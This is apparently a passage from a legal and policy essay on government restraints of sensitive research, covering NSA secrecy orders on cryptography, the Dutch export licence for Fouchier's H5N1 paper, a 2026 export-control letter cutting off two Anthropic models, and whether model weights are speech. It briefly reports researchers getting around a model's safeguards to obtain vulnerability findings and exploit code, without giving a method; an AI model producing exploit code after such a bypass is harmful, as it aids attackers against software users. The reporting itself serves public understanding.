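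One reason may be that the Act is easy to avoid. An inventor who would rather publish than own the invention does not have to apply for a patent. Inventors can even do both, because American law lets them publish first and apply within a year, and a secrecy order is useless once the invention is public. A reform that took effect in 2013 widened this exception, especially for disclosures abroad. Nestor would narrow it for inventions that attract secrecy orders, but only if the government also told inventors more clearly which subjects are sensitive.

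The government does not rely on the Act for its own most valuable secrets either. In 1937 an Army board decided that two inventions by the codebreaker William Friedman were too important for any patent application, even a secret one.

### The orders against Davida and Nicolai

Governments did nearly all serious work on codes until the 1970s. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published a method that lets two people agree on a secret key over a line that others can tap. The NSA considered the method classified, though it accepted that Diffie and Hellman had devised it without access to classified material. They applied for a patent the following year, when the method was already public, so the Invention Secrecy Act gave the NSA no chance to keep it secret.

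In April 1978 the NSA obtained secrecy orders on two inventions by civilians. George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin-Milwaukee, had designed a device for encrypting computer data. Carl Nicolai and his partners in Seattle had designed a speech scrambler for radios and telephones.

Bremer (1978), a letter from the patent lawyer of a Wisconsin research foundation, enclosed a secrecy order that was almost certainly the one issued to Davida. The order forbade him to describe the invention to anyone who did not already know about it. He had to warn any American he had already told. If he had told a foreigner, he had to report that person's name to the Patent Office and keep quiet about the order.

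Davida's university got the order lifted within about two months. Bremer wrote that the foundation had not used the formal procedure for challenging it, and that the university's administrators had apparently persuaded the officials behind it to reconsider. The administrators also had a possible legal argument that the NSA had no right to request the order. The National Science Foundation had funded Davida's work, and the House committee later concluded that when one agency has a property interest in an invention, no other agency may request an order.

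The NSA's experts disagreed about Nicolai's scrambler. According to an internal history quoted in Vumetric's *Newly Declassified NSA Document on Cryptography in the 1970s* (2021), neither the research directorate nor the directorate responsible for secure communications thought it should be classified. One official, Howard Rosenblum, pointed out that Nicolai had used "well-known, open-source techniques". The NSA's director, Admiral Bobby Inman, chose to "err on the side of national security" and requested the secrecy order anyway. Nicolai and his partners fought it in public, and the government withdrew it later that year.

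Both inventors won by protesting publicly, which worked only because they had allies and a sympathetic press. Neither got a ruling that would protect later inventors. Inman told Congress in 1980 that the NSA had seven secrecy orders in force, six on inventions from the 1930s and one from 1967.

### Voluntary review by the NSA

Inman still thought that open discussion of cryptography could damage the NSA's ability to read foreign messages. He wanted to see papers before they were published, but in May 1978 Justice Department lawyers had advised the White House that using arms export rules to restrain civilian cryptographers' ideas was unconstitutional. The lawyers thought a requirement to submit papers for review might survive in court if it had precise guidelines and proper safeguards. Inman disagreed with their view of the export rules and told Congress that people hire lawyers to support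 positions they have already taken.

The American Council on Education, a university association, set up a study group of academics and an NSA lawyer to look for a compromise. Before it finished, the House committee warned that the group's public members had accepted "on faith" the NSA's claim that civilian cryptography threatened national security. In 1981 the group recommended that authors voluntarily send their papers to the NSA before publication. The agency could ask for changes, and an advisory committee would consider disputes, but the author would have the final say. Davida, a member of the group, dissented because he thought the NSA had not shown that any restraint was necessary.

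Some researchers sent their papers to the NSA and others did not, and the agency could not punish those who didn't. The arrangement gave the agency early notice of new work and a chance to raise objections. It also depended on everyone with a copy of a paper complying with the agency's requests. In 1989 the NSA asked Xerox not to publish a paper by its researcher Ralph Merkle on fast encryption software. Xerox agreed, but a reviewer gave a copy to John Gilmore, a programmer and civil liberties activist, who posted it on the internet.

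The Patent Office also continued to issue secrecy orders. In January 1987, at the Army's request, it issued one on a method for proving identity without revealing a password. The inventors were Israelis who had already lectured on it in several countries. The government lifted the order within days, reportedly after the NSA itself intervened.

According to *An Early History of the Crypto Wars* (Sean, 2015), Inman later thought he should have worried less about the academics, and said he would have been more interested in how quickly they could make their systems available. He had underestimated the large benefits of civilian cryptography, which went on to protect banking, medical records and much of the government's own traffic. The damage to the NSA's codebreaking is mostly secret, so outsiders cannot easily weigh it against those benefits.

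### The weaknesses announced in December 2026

The cryptographers of the 1970s mainly published ways to protect messages. On December 5, 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that they had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Each company's researchers had found them separately while testing unreleased models. The companies promptly told the US government and consulted it about "what to disclose and when". They restricted access to the findings and said they would not publish their methods or exactly when they made the discoveries.

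The joint statement does not mention a pause in research. Two days earlier, *The New York Times* had reported that the NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause. Faisal (2026), in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*, writes that the agency also wanted to limit further work to a small team coordinating closely with it. A Reuters report carried by Geo News, *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), added that Google had paused too, in November, and that Anthropic had held back since October. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, was less sure that every company had complied.

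Neither the statement nor these reports cite a legal power behind the request, so the companies' cooperation appears to have been legally voluntary, though they may not have felt free to refuse. VandeHei also reports that the NSA scrutinises unreleased models and that the administration has "rejected or pulled back several" of them, which he compares to "a secret regulatory regime". A company that needs the government's goodwill to release its next product has a strong reason to agree to a pause.

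The Invention Secrecy Act would help the NSA only if the companies tried to patent their methods. Officials might be able to classify a company team's findings, but only if the team began working for the government or under its control. One of Reuters' sources said some non-American cryptographers could lose access to their own work in this way.

According to Reuters, the NSA is considering much firmer rules that would require security clearances for sensitive cryptographic work in the AI industry, give the NSA a first look at significant findings, and limit customers' ability to use AI to find weaknesses. Reuters could not establish whether these would be legal requirements or who would enforce them. A compulsory first look would resemble the review that the Justice Department's lawyers considered in 1978, and would probably need the same safeguards to survive a legal challenge.

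People who rely on encryption learned little about their own exposure. On December 2, the NSA and two other federal bodies said that American companies had made discoveries affecting some cryptography in use, but that there was no immediate and widespread threat. A separate NSA notice that day described "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information". The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) notes that Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two statements, and that the companies' statement does not reveal whether the flaws affect the mathematics behind bitcoin's signatures.

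The government and both companies urged everyone to move quickly to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to resist quantum computers. These newer methods use different mathematics and do not have the same weaknesses, according to the joint statement. A bank can follow this advice without knowing which algorithm is weak, but it won't know which of its systems to replace first.

### Should the research wait?

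Shafi Goldwasser, a cryptographer who won the Turing Award, argued in *Fortune* on December 4 for careful disclosure but against slowing research. She did not think anyone could assume such discoveries would stay inside one country or a few laboratories. If a rival finds the same flaw while American researchers are idle, defenders lose the warning they might have had. Cryptographers also trust a system because many people have tried and failed to break it, so they have less reason to trust a replacement that fewer people have tried to break.

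Christopher Soghoian, an independent security expert, made a similar point to Reuters about the NSA's proposals. "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math," he said, predicting that foreign companies would do the research Americans could not. One of Reuters' sources cited estimates that Chinese models were only 90 days behind American ones. If that is right, the nearly two months Anthropic had reportedly lost were a large part of its lead.

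The case for delaying publication is that cryptography takes a long time to replace. An attacker could use a published method almost at once. Anthropic and OpenAI do not expect to finish replacing their own systems until the first half of 2027, even after bringing the work forward by years, and hospitals and small governments will probably take longer. Spies can also record encrypted messages now and decrypt them later, and no upgrade will protect the copies they already have.

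These are strong reasons to keep a working attack secret for a while, which Goldwasser's call for careful disclosure allows, but weaker reasons to stop looking for flaws. The best argument for pausing the research itself is the risk that someone will steal the methods it finds. VandeHei reports that intelligence officials feared China might steal the companies' work, which the companies guard themselves. OpenAI's Sam Altman said on a podcast that the government was right to decide how such sensitive research proceeds and who sees the results.

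The NSA is an awkward choice for that role because a flaw that only it knows about can help it read foreign messages. If it learned of flaws first, it would have a reason to prefer a longer delay than users need. An outside body could limit this conflict of interest by setting a publication date, or by requiring publication once the replacement of old systems reached a set point, but the companies' statement specifies neither.

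## Export licences for research papers and AI models

Export law is harder to avoid than a patent secrecy order, which an inventor can escape by never applying for a patent. Export law can apply as soon as someone sends technical information abroad or shows it to a foreigner at home. Legislators wrote it mainly for goods, such as machine tools and radar parts, but the Dutch government used it in 2012 to demand a licence for Ron Fouchier's bird flu paper, and the US government used it in 2026 to cut off access to two AI models.

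### How information becomes an export

The main American statute on dual-use exports is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) applies it through the Export Administration Regulations. The regulations cover goods, software and "technology", which means roughly the information someone needs to develop, produce or use a product. Technology can take the form of a blueprint or an engineer's spoken explanation.

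The Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.13 Export* covers both sending an item out of the United States in any manner and releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside the country. Lawyers call the second a deemed export because the law treats it as an export to the country where the recipient most recently held citizenship or permanent residency. Under this rule, a company in Ohio that shows a controlled design to a visiting Chinese engineer has exported the design to China. American citizens and permanent residents are not foreign persons, wherever they were born.

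The Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.15 Release* defines "release" to include a foreign person's inspection of an item, if it reveals technology or source code, and a spoken or written exchange of either. The rule on deemed exports does not cover object code, the version of a program that a computer runs and people can hardly read. A foreign employee in the United States may therefore use a controlled program even when reading its source code would require a licence.

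BIS keeps a list of controlled items, and whether an export needs a licence depends on the item and the destination. It also restricts unlisted items for certain uses and users, such as foreign military intelligence agencies. If BIS sees such a risk, it can send a company an is-informed letter, which says that the company now needs a licence for a particular export. The letter takes effect at once, without the public comment period that usually precedes a new rule. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that the Commerce Department has used these letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. The department does not publish the letters, which often precede a public rule on the same subject.

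A company that disagrees with a decision under the 2018 Act has few ways to contest it, because Congress exempted most of these decisions from the statute that people normally use to challenge federal agencies in court. The company usually has to argue that officials exceeded their legal powers or violated the Constitution.

### Published information and fundamental research

Two exclusions keep most science outside these rules. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 734.7 Published*, unclassified technology or software is not subject to the regulations once it is available to the public "without restrictions upon its further dissemination". Making it available in a library, at an open conference or on a public website is enough. The exclusion also covers a manuscript sent to co-authors, editors or reviewers, at home or abroad, if the author intends it to become public on acceptance. Nobody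 has to apply for the exclusion, and its text sets no conditions about how dangerous the information is or whether officials agreed to its release.

The other exclusion covers technology that arises from fundamental research and "is intended to be published", in the words of the Bureau of Industry and Security. It covers the results of the research, but not any controlled technology that the researchers receive to carry it out. Both exclusions depend on openness, so a university can lose its exclusion by giving a sponsor a veto over publication.

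Two kinds of files remain subject to the export regulations even after publication: some encryption software, and files posted online that are ready to go into a 3D printer or a computer-controlled machine tool to produce a gun or its frame. The Commerce Department added the rule on gun files in 2020, when it took over export control of many civilian firearms from the State Department. Without that rule, anyone could have removed a gun file from export control by posting it online. The department can evidently keep dangerous files under control after publication, but it has no such rule for pathogens or AI models.

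### The licence for Fouchier's paper

European Union law similarly excludes information in the public domain and basic scientific research. But a manuscript being sent to a journal is not yet in the public domain. Under the current American rules, a virologist in Wisconsin could send a paper to an editor in London without a licence. The Dutch government held that Fouchier needed one to send his paper from Rotterdam to *Science* in the United States.

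Many Dutch officials wanted to block the paper on altering H5N1 altogether but had no law that allowed it, according to Arms Control Law's *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research*. Only export control let them assess the manuscript before publication. H5N1 was on the EU's list of controlled pathogens, so the government could treat the methods for altering it as controlled technology unless an exclusion applied.

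Fouchier at first planned to publish without a licence, though he risked up to six years in prison and a fine of about $102,000. His group eventually applied for one, and the government granted it in April 2012.

His employer, the Erasmus Medical Center, then went to court to establish that it had never needed permission. On September 20, 2013, the District Court of North Holland in Haarlem ruled for the government. It concluded that judges must read the exception for basic research strictly, because the EU regulation and a United Nations Security Council resolution both aim to prevent the spread of dangerous weapons, and that Erasmus had needed a licence.

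If the exception for fundamental research is read strictly, a lot of biology could require an export licence. Koos van der Bruggen, a political scientist who had worked on biosecurity for the Royal Netherlands Academy of Arts and Sciences, told Arms Control Law that he sometimes wondered whether purely fundamental research still existed in the life sciences. Scientists think about applications from the start, partly because funders expect them to. Fouchier called the H5N1 work fundamental when he argued about the licence, but at other times he described it as a way to prevent bird flu or find vaccines. Many scientists would have the same difficulty, because promising practical benefits helps them win grants but weakens their claim to the exception. A strict reading would still affect only research on listed pathogens and other controlled subjects.

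On July 15, 2015, the appeal court in Amsterdam annulled the ruling without deciding whether it was right. Erasmus had applied for a licence and received it, so the judges held that it had nothing to appeal and that the lower court should never have heard the case. The following month, the Dutch government told a meeting of experts on biological weapons that the legal process had vindicated its approach, although the only judgment in its favour had been annulled.

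Nobody knows, therefore, whether the H5N1 work was basic research or whether the government was entitled to demand a licence. As Van der Bruggen read the appeal judgment, a scientist could get an answer either by going to court before applying for a licence or by applying and suing if the government refused. Either would probably delay the paper for years. A scientist who published without a licence might get a ruling sooner, but as a defendant in a criminal case. Most scientists in that position will apply for the licence, and if they get it, they lose the chance to have a court decide whether they needed it.

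The judgments also did not settle whether publishing in a Dutch journal counts as an export when readers abroad can open the paper within minutes. Van der Bruggen thought that formally no licence should be needed for publication within the Netherlands, and perhaps within the EU, but that the government might disagree. Conference talks and emails raise the same problem. Fouchier had described his findings in Malta before anyone mentioned a licence, and he later stopped discussing the disputed details.

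The Academy had suggested a less legalistic approach, in which scientists could consult an independent standing commission throughout a project. In October 2014 the government rejected the idea because it thought its export control and biosecurity offices had enough expertise. Van der Bruggen objected that neither office was independent and that dual-use research raises questions beyond export control. The EU replaced its export regulation in 2021 but kept the exception for basic research, again without saying how the exception applies to a paper like Fouchier's.

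### A category for model weights

The first American export control written for AI model weights lasted only a few months. The Biden administration introduced it in January 2025, in its last week in office, as part of the AI Diffusion Rule, which dealt mainly with advanced chips. The rule added category 4E091 to the control list, covering the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. California later used the same threshold in SB 53.

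Companies could not have sent such weights to countries under an American arms embargo, including China and Russia. Elsewhere, only companies headquartered in the United States or certain close allies could have stored them, and only in data centres that met strict security standards, according to Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*. The rule exempted all open-weight models, however capable, and any closed model less powerful than the best open one. Each stronger open release could therefore have exempted more closed models. This would have avoided pointless controls, since a spy has little reason to steal a model weaker than one anyone can download. But it also made the limits on dangerous capability depend partly on what the least cautious developer chose to publish.

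The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, two days before companies had to start complying with most of it. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) formally rescinded the rule, effective November 19, 2026, and notes that officials never enforced the earlier rule. The government therefore had no working category for models or weights in June 2026, when it decided that two AI models were too dangerous for foreigners to use, and had to rely on an is-informed letter.

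### The letter of June 12, 2026

Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which shared an underlying model, three days earlier. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small number of partners who use it to find and fix security flaws. Researchers at Amazon then found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw.

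The two sides disagreed about how serious the bypass was. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said that it enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the flaws were minor. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports both accounts. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) adds that every other model the company tested could produce the same demonstration, including several weaker ones and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but if it is correct, the order kept foreigners from getting help that they could easily get elsewhere.

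Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent the letter on a Friday evening. It required Anthropic to get a licence before exporting either model "to any destination worldwide" or giving any foreign person access to it, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The requirement covered Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone, including millions of Americans whom the order did not cover.

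The government did not publish the letter, but Bloomberg did on June 16. Two days later several members of Congress wrote to the department. The Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026) calls the order "a significant new application of export control authorities". More than 100 cybersecurity researchers objected that the ban was hindering legitimate defensive work (Baran, *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, 2026).

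On June 26 Lutnick sent another letter, which allowed the companies and organisations on an attached list to use Mythos 5. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* quotes his finding that "appropriate safeguards are in place" for these trusted partners. Their foreign employees and Anthropic's could also use it. This was a familiar form of controlled access, with the government choosing the recipients. Fable 5, the model with more safeguards, remained unavailable because the second letter did not mention it.

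Lutnick lifted the whole requirement on June 30. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases but also rejected harmless requests from programmers more often. It had also promised to give the government early access to its most capable models, report significant bypasses quickly, and set aside staff and computing power for joint research. Baran writes that the June 30 letter cited such commitments as the basis for lifting the controls and reserved the right to reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke its commitments. Anthropic restored general access to Fable 5 the next day.

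### The two legal grounds

Lutnick's first letter cited two powers, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One is a section of the 2018 Act that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation that lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia.

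The rule covered every foreigner, so a Canadian accountant needed a licence as much as a Russian intelligence officer did. Officials understandably worried that a foreign intelligence service might want an AI model that is good at hacking, but a risk concerning a short list of countries doesn't obviously justify a worldwide rule. The letter also did not specify which military uses the models made possible, according to the Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*. The best practical defence of the worldwide rule, which the letter did not include, is that people can easily hide where they are on the internet, so an order limited to a few countries might have been easy to evade.

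The other power, which covers emerging technologies, is not limited to a list of countries. However, the same section of the Act requires the president to set up a process in which several departments identify these technologies together. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that the order had not gone through interagency review and did not need to (S&P Global, 2026). His answer is more convincing for an is-informed letter, which BIS can send on its own, than for an interim control on an emerging technology.

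### Is a model's reply a release of technology?

Whichever power Lutnick used, the licence requirement could apply only to an export. A user who types a question into Fable 5 receives an answer but not the model's weights, design or source code. If that exchange transfers no technology, the department had no authority to require a licence for it.

The department's past positions support that view. BIS explained in 2016 that "potential access" to technology is not a release, because it does not reveal anything. In three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, it also said that using software remotely in the cloud is not an export, as long as the provider does not transfer technology or source code. Mayer Brown notes that the industry has relied widely on those opinions and that they were still on the BIS website when the letter went out. BIS can change its position, but companies might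 reasonably expect some warning first.

In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS regulate foreigners' remote access to controlled technology. Mayer Brown treats the bill as evidence that legislators thought BIS needed new authority to do this. This helps opponents of the order but is not decisive, since one chamber's vote on a later bill is weak evidence of what an Act of 2018 means, and legislators sometimes pass a law simply to remove doubt about what existing law allows.

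The department could answer that enough questions will reveal much of what makes a model valuable. In distillation, a developer collects many answers from a strong model and uses them to train another. Anthropic has accused Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, of doing this to its models. The department could argue that if a competitor can get most of a model's abilities through its replies, providing those replies counts as releasing the model.

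The Harvard Law Review essay compares distilling a chatbot's answers with reverse-engineering object code. A skilled programmer can slowly and imperfectly reconstruct a program's source code from its object code, yet the regulations expressly exclude object code from the deemed export rule. On that reasoning, the risk of distillation should not make using a chatbot a release either. The comparison seems right for an ordinary user, who asks a few dozen questions a day and reconstructs nothing. It fits less well for someone who sends millions of questions to copy the model. A rule limited to such users might be defensible, but Lutnick's letter covered everyone.

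The order had a stronger legal basis for employees who handle the weights directly. Rozenshtein calls the weights "the actual technology item itself", and the 2025 rule listed them as technology. But that rule is gone, and a lawyer might argue that the weights, as a file of numbers that only a computer can use, are closer to object code, so showing them to a foreign colleague in California is not a deemed export. Sending the file abroad would be an export in either case. Rozenshtein points out that a control on employees might have excluded some of the researchers Anthropic needed to fix the problem, which may be why Lutnick exempted them in his second letter.

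### Are the answers themselves controlled?

Another theory is that a single answer from a model might be controlled technology, because it might contain information that someone needs to build or use a controlled item. A Just Security article on model outputs gives as examples code for a missile guidance system and plans for an advanced radar part. This theory avoids the question of whether using a model releases it, because the company has clearly released the answer if the user can read it.

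This theory fits the regulations well, and an AI company should probably take it seriously whatever happens to Lutnick's letter. If an American engineer may not email certain radar plans to a customer in Iran, it would be odd if the engineer's employer could send them through a chatbot. As with nuclear secrets, such transfers are hard to detect, because a company would need to recognise controlled information among billions of answers and know each recipient's nationality. Some answers would also fall under the published exclusion because they repeat textbook material.

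The theory does not justify the letter Lutnick actually wrote. As the Harvard Law Review essay points out, the letter named the two models but did not mention particular answers or the controlled items they might help someone develop. It also applied before anyone had asked a question, when any dangerous answer was only a possibility. Nearly all the answers it stopped would have been about ordinary matters such as spreadsheets and homework. The department would have had to argue that Anthropic's filters were so unreliable that only a complete ban could stop the few dangerous answers. Rozenshtein thought the blanket ban depended on whether this was true, which no court ever examined.

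### Does the published exclusion apply?

The essay also suggests that Anthropic had "a plausible out" in the exclusion for published material. Fable 5 was on general sale, and the regulation's examples of publication include subscriptions open to any individual who wants to buy the information.

Anthropic sells Fable 5 subscribers the model's answers but takes great care that nobody outside the company can copy its weights, so it is hard to call the weights published. The argument that they are published is even weaker for Mythos 5, which only selected partners could use.

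But the department's theory strengthens the argument. If a user who queries a model receives its technology, then Anthropic had been offering that technology to nearly anyone with a credit card, and the department would have trouble explaining why it was not already public. If using the model does not reveal its technology, there was nothing to license. The department could reply that Anthropic attaches conditions to its service, forbids customers to train competing models on the answers and does not sell to some countries, including China. The exclusion requires that technology be available without restrictions on further dissemination, so these limits may be enough to rule it out.

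The government could have considered economic sanctions instead. The Treasury's sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud services, which suggests that sanctions law can reach remote access more easily. However, the main sanctions statute bars the president from restricting "informational materials", and a judge might well decide that a chatbot's answers qualify. The Harvard Law Review essay considers this alternative even weaker than the one Lutnick chose. Putting such models on the control list temporarily would have been more orderly. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could use an existing holding category for emerging technologies, with published technical criteria, so that every developer would know which models were covered.

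### The lawsuit that ended early

Legion LegalTech, an American company that had built its legal software on Fable 5 and had employees in Canada, sued in federal court in Washington on June 23 to have the order cancelled. It described the damage to its business as "immediate, irreparable, and existential", according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) reports the company's argument that the order went beyond the export statute. Legion also argued that Fable and its answers were informational materials.

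Legion dropped the case after Anthropic restored access, as its law firm, Spencer Fane, confirms in *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. No judge ruled on its arguments. American courts sometimes continue with a case after the government withdraws an order, if the government could easily issue it again, and Lutnick had reserved the right to do so. But Legion was a small company with its service back, and it had little reason to pay for more litigation. Diana Shutzer, one of Legion's lawyers, said that every company building on American AI still faced "the same threat of arbitrary disruption".

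The Dutch and American disputes ended in much the same way, with permission granted and the law unsettled.

| Question | Dutch licence for the H5N1 paper | Is-informed letter on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Who invoked export law? | The Dutch government, after learning of the findings | The US Commerce Secretary, three days after release |
| What did officials have to show? | That the paper contained technology for a listed pathogen and that no exclusion applied | An unacceptable risk of military intelligence use, or an emerging technology essential to national security |
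| Who reviewed the decision? | A district court, whose ruling the appeal court annulled | No court, because the only known challenger withdrew |
| What could people still see or use? | The full paper, once the government granted the licence | Nothing at first, then Mythos 5 for listed partners, then both models |
| How long did it last? | Until the licence came in April 2012 | 18 days |

In both cases officials could end the dispute whenever they chose by granting permission. That is better for the applicant than a refusal, but it also lets a government keep using a power that might not survive a full hearing. Waiting for a hearing harms a company that loses customers every day much more than a laboratory whose paper is delayed.

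### The unpublished review framework

On June 2, ten days before the letter, President Trump had signed an executive order on advanced AI. The order was supposed to rely on cooperation, and it said that nothing in the relevant section authorised a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Under the order, the National Security Agency uses classified tests to decide which models are "covered frontier models". The developer is then expected to give the government access for 30 days, according to a separate Just Security analysis.

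The White House reportedly completed the framework for these reviews in early August but has not published it. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that participation is voluntary and that the text says nothing in it should be read as restricting open models once developers have released them. Hess (2026), in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*, goes further and describes American open-weight models as exempt. The wording Axios reports would still allow a model to be reviewed before its release, which is the only time a review could prevent anything. Outsiders cannot check which description is right without the text. In October, Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, still listed as unclear which models the framework covers and who has access to it.

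Critics doubt that the system is voluntary. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the June letter showed every developer what might happen if it refused a request. On June 26, two weeks after the letter, OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 model to a small group of partners at the government's request, and it waited until July for approval of a broad launch. The Center is a progressive organisation and a frequent critic of the president, but its reading is plausible, because a company that has just seen a competitor lose its best product overnight will probably find it hard to refuse.

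The Center wants Congress to let the president restrict a dangerous model temporarily, with public disclosure and access to the courts. Days before the letter arrived, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had also argued that the government should be able to block a model that outside assessors find unacceptably risky, with protection against arbitrary decisions and political favouritism. The argument in Washington is therefore more about whether the government must explain a decision to stop a release than about whether it should ever stop one.

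### Why sparing published files rewards publication

Export controls exclude published information for good reasons. Requiring a licence would not undo publication, and a rule against discussing the information would burden law-abiding Americans while foreigners read it freely. The exclusion is also simple to apply, since anyone can check whether a file is on a public website.

A developer can avoid the licence requirement by publishing. Suppose a company has a model whose weights would need a licence under a rule like the one from January 2025, and some foreign researchers want to study it for safety flaws. The company needs a licence to send the weights to ten of them under a strict contract, but not to post the weights for anyone to download. The more careful choice therefore brings paperwork, delay and a risk of prosecution that the careless one avoids. The rule for fundamental research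 has the same effect on a smaller scale, because scientists lose their exemption if they agree to hold back the dangerous parts of their results.

BIS might try to stop a developer from posting controlled weights by arguing that the upload is itself an export, and an is-informed letter sent beforehand would help its case. But the regulation gives posting on a public website as an example of publication and does not require anyone's consent. An order against posting would also face a free-speech challenge. If the upload went ahead, punishing the developer would not remove the copies. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work after publication, but only at the right chokepoints.

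The June order also gave customers a reason to prefer open models, because nobody can switch off a model that a company runs on its own machines. According to a Lawfare article, the Japanese company Sakana advertised a new model as having "frontier capability without the risk of export controls", while Palantir, an American defence contractor, advised customers to use open-weight models so that they could "control their fate". *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*, published by Transformer, points out that two Chinese developers, Moonshot and Z.ai, released strong models around the week of the ban, one under a permissive licence and the other with open weights. It acknowledges that this does not prove they matched Mythos. But foreign customers who needed a replacement that week had alternatives that American officials had no power to withdraw.

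Few companies that sell access to a closed model would publish its weights just to avoid a licence application, because they earn a great deal from keeping the weights secret. The exclusion is more likely to influence a developer that is already undecided, such as a university laboratory, or a company that wants to weaken a stronger competitor by giving its own model away. Those developers may also be the least able to afford export lawyers, which would make the unregulated option of publishing more attractive to them.

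One way to remove the incentive is to treat publication itself as the export, as the Dutch government did with Fouchier's paper. The developer would then need permission however many people received the file. But officials would have to judge each release in advance, and the Dutch courts never settled whether this was lawful even for a single paper. Another way is to control something other than the file, as the November 2026 rule does with chips. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to a foreign data centre if they know it will provide large amounts of computing power to companies based in China and certain other countries. Training or running the largest models takes many such chips, whether or not the weights are public, so the rule can still slow down a company that has downloaded them. It does little to restrict a smaller model that runs on a few machines the user already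 owns.

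## Whether code and model weights are protected speech

A developer who wanted to post model weights against the government's wishes would probably invoke the First Amendment, and a judge would first have to decide whether weights are speech. The government can restrict them much as it restricts a chemical or a machine part unless they are speech, in which case it needs stronger reasons and better evidence. The main precedents concern other computer files, including encryption programs, a tool for copying DVDs and designs for 3D-printed guns.

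### Levels of scrutiny

Calling speech "protected" often blurs two questions that judges separate. The first is whether the First Amendment applies to an activity at all, or, as lawyers put it, "covers" the activity. If it does, the second is whether the government may still be allowed to restrict it, which depends on how strong a justification the judge requires.

| Level | When judges apply it | What the government must show |
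|---|---|---|
| Rational basis | The law does not restrict speech | Almost nothing. The challenger must show that the law has no rational link to a legitimate aim |
| Intermediate scrutiny | The law aims at something other than a message but restricts some speech along the way | A substantial interest unrelated to suppressing expression, and a restriction no greater than that interest requires |
| Strict scrutiny | The law targets speech for its content | A compelling interest, and a law narrowly tailored to it |
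| Prior restraint | An order or licensing rule stops speech before publication | For an order, direct, immediate and irreparable harm. For a licensing rule, procedural safeguards as well as a good reason |

Intermediate scrutiny comes largely from *United States v. O'Brien* (1968), in which the Supreme Court upheld a man's conviction for burning his draft card. The government wanted people to keep their cards so that the draft would run smoothly, regardless of what burning one was meant to express. Strict scrutiny is much harder to satisfy, but the government sometimes succeeds in national security cases. In 2010 the Supreme Court upheld a ban on training terrorist groups, even in peaceful methods.

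Because evidence of a hazard is usually weak, the level of scrutiny can decide the case. If the First Amendment does not apply, the government can justify its rule with a plausible fear of harm. Under intermediate scrutiny, the Supreme Court explained in a 1994 case about cable television, the government must show that the harms are "real, not merely conjectural" and that its rule would reduce them. A ban on releasing one company's weights might fail the second requirement if anyone could already download an equally capable model.

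### Encryption programs and DVDs

In the 1990s the State Department treated strong encryption software as a weapon for export purposes. Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student in mathematics at Berkeley, wrote an encryption program called Snuffle and wanted to publish its source code and a paper about it. The department told him he needed a licence for both, and he sued. A trial judge ruled in 1996 that the source code was speech and suggested that object code was too.

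In 1999 two of the three judges on a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, found that encryption source code was speech because cryptographers used it to state ideas precisely and to let colleagues check them. Their reasoning, which Judge Cheryl Krause (2026) reviews in *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey*, depended on how people in the field used the code. The dissenting judge thought encryption code was a building tool whose ultimate purpose was to encrypt messages. The majority left open whether object code could be speech, because the case file contained no evidence that anyone used it to communicate.

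The full court withdrew this opinion to rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules and the rehearing never took place. *Bernstein* is therefore not binding precedent, though it is still the origin of the slogan "code is speech". In *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, Rozenshtein (2024) considers the slogan a mistake and reads the case as establishing only that being code does not stop something from being speech.

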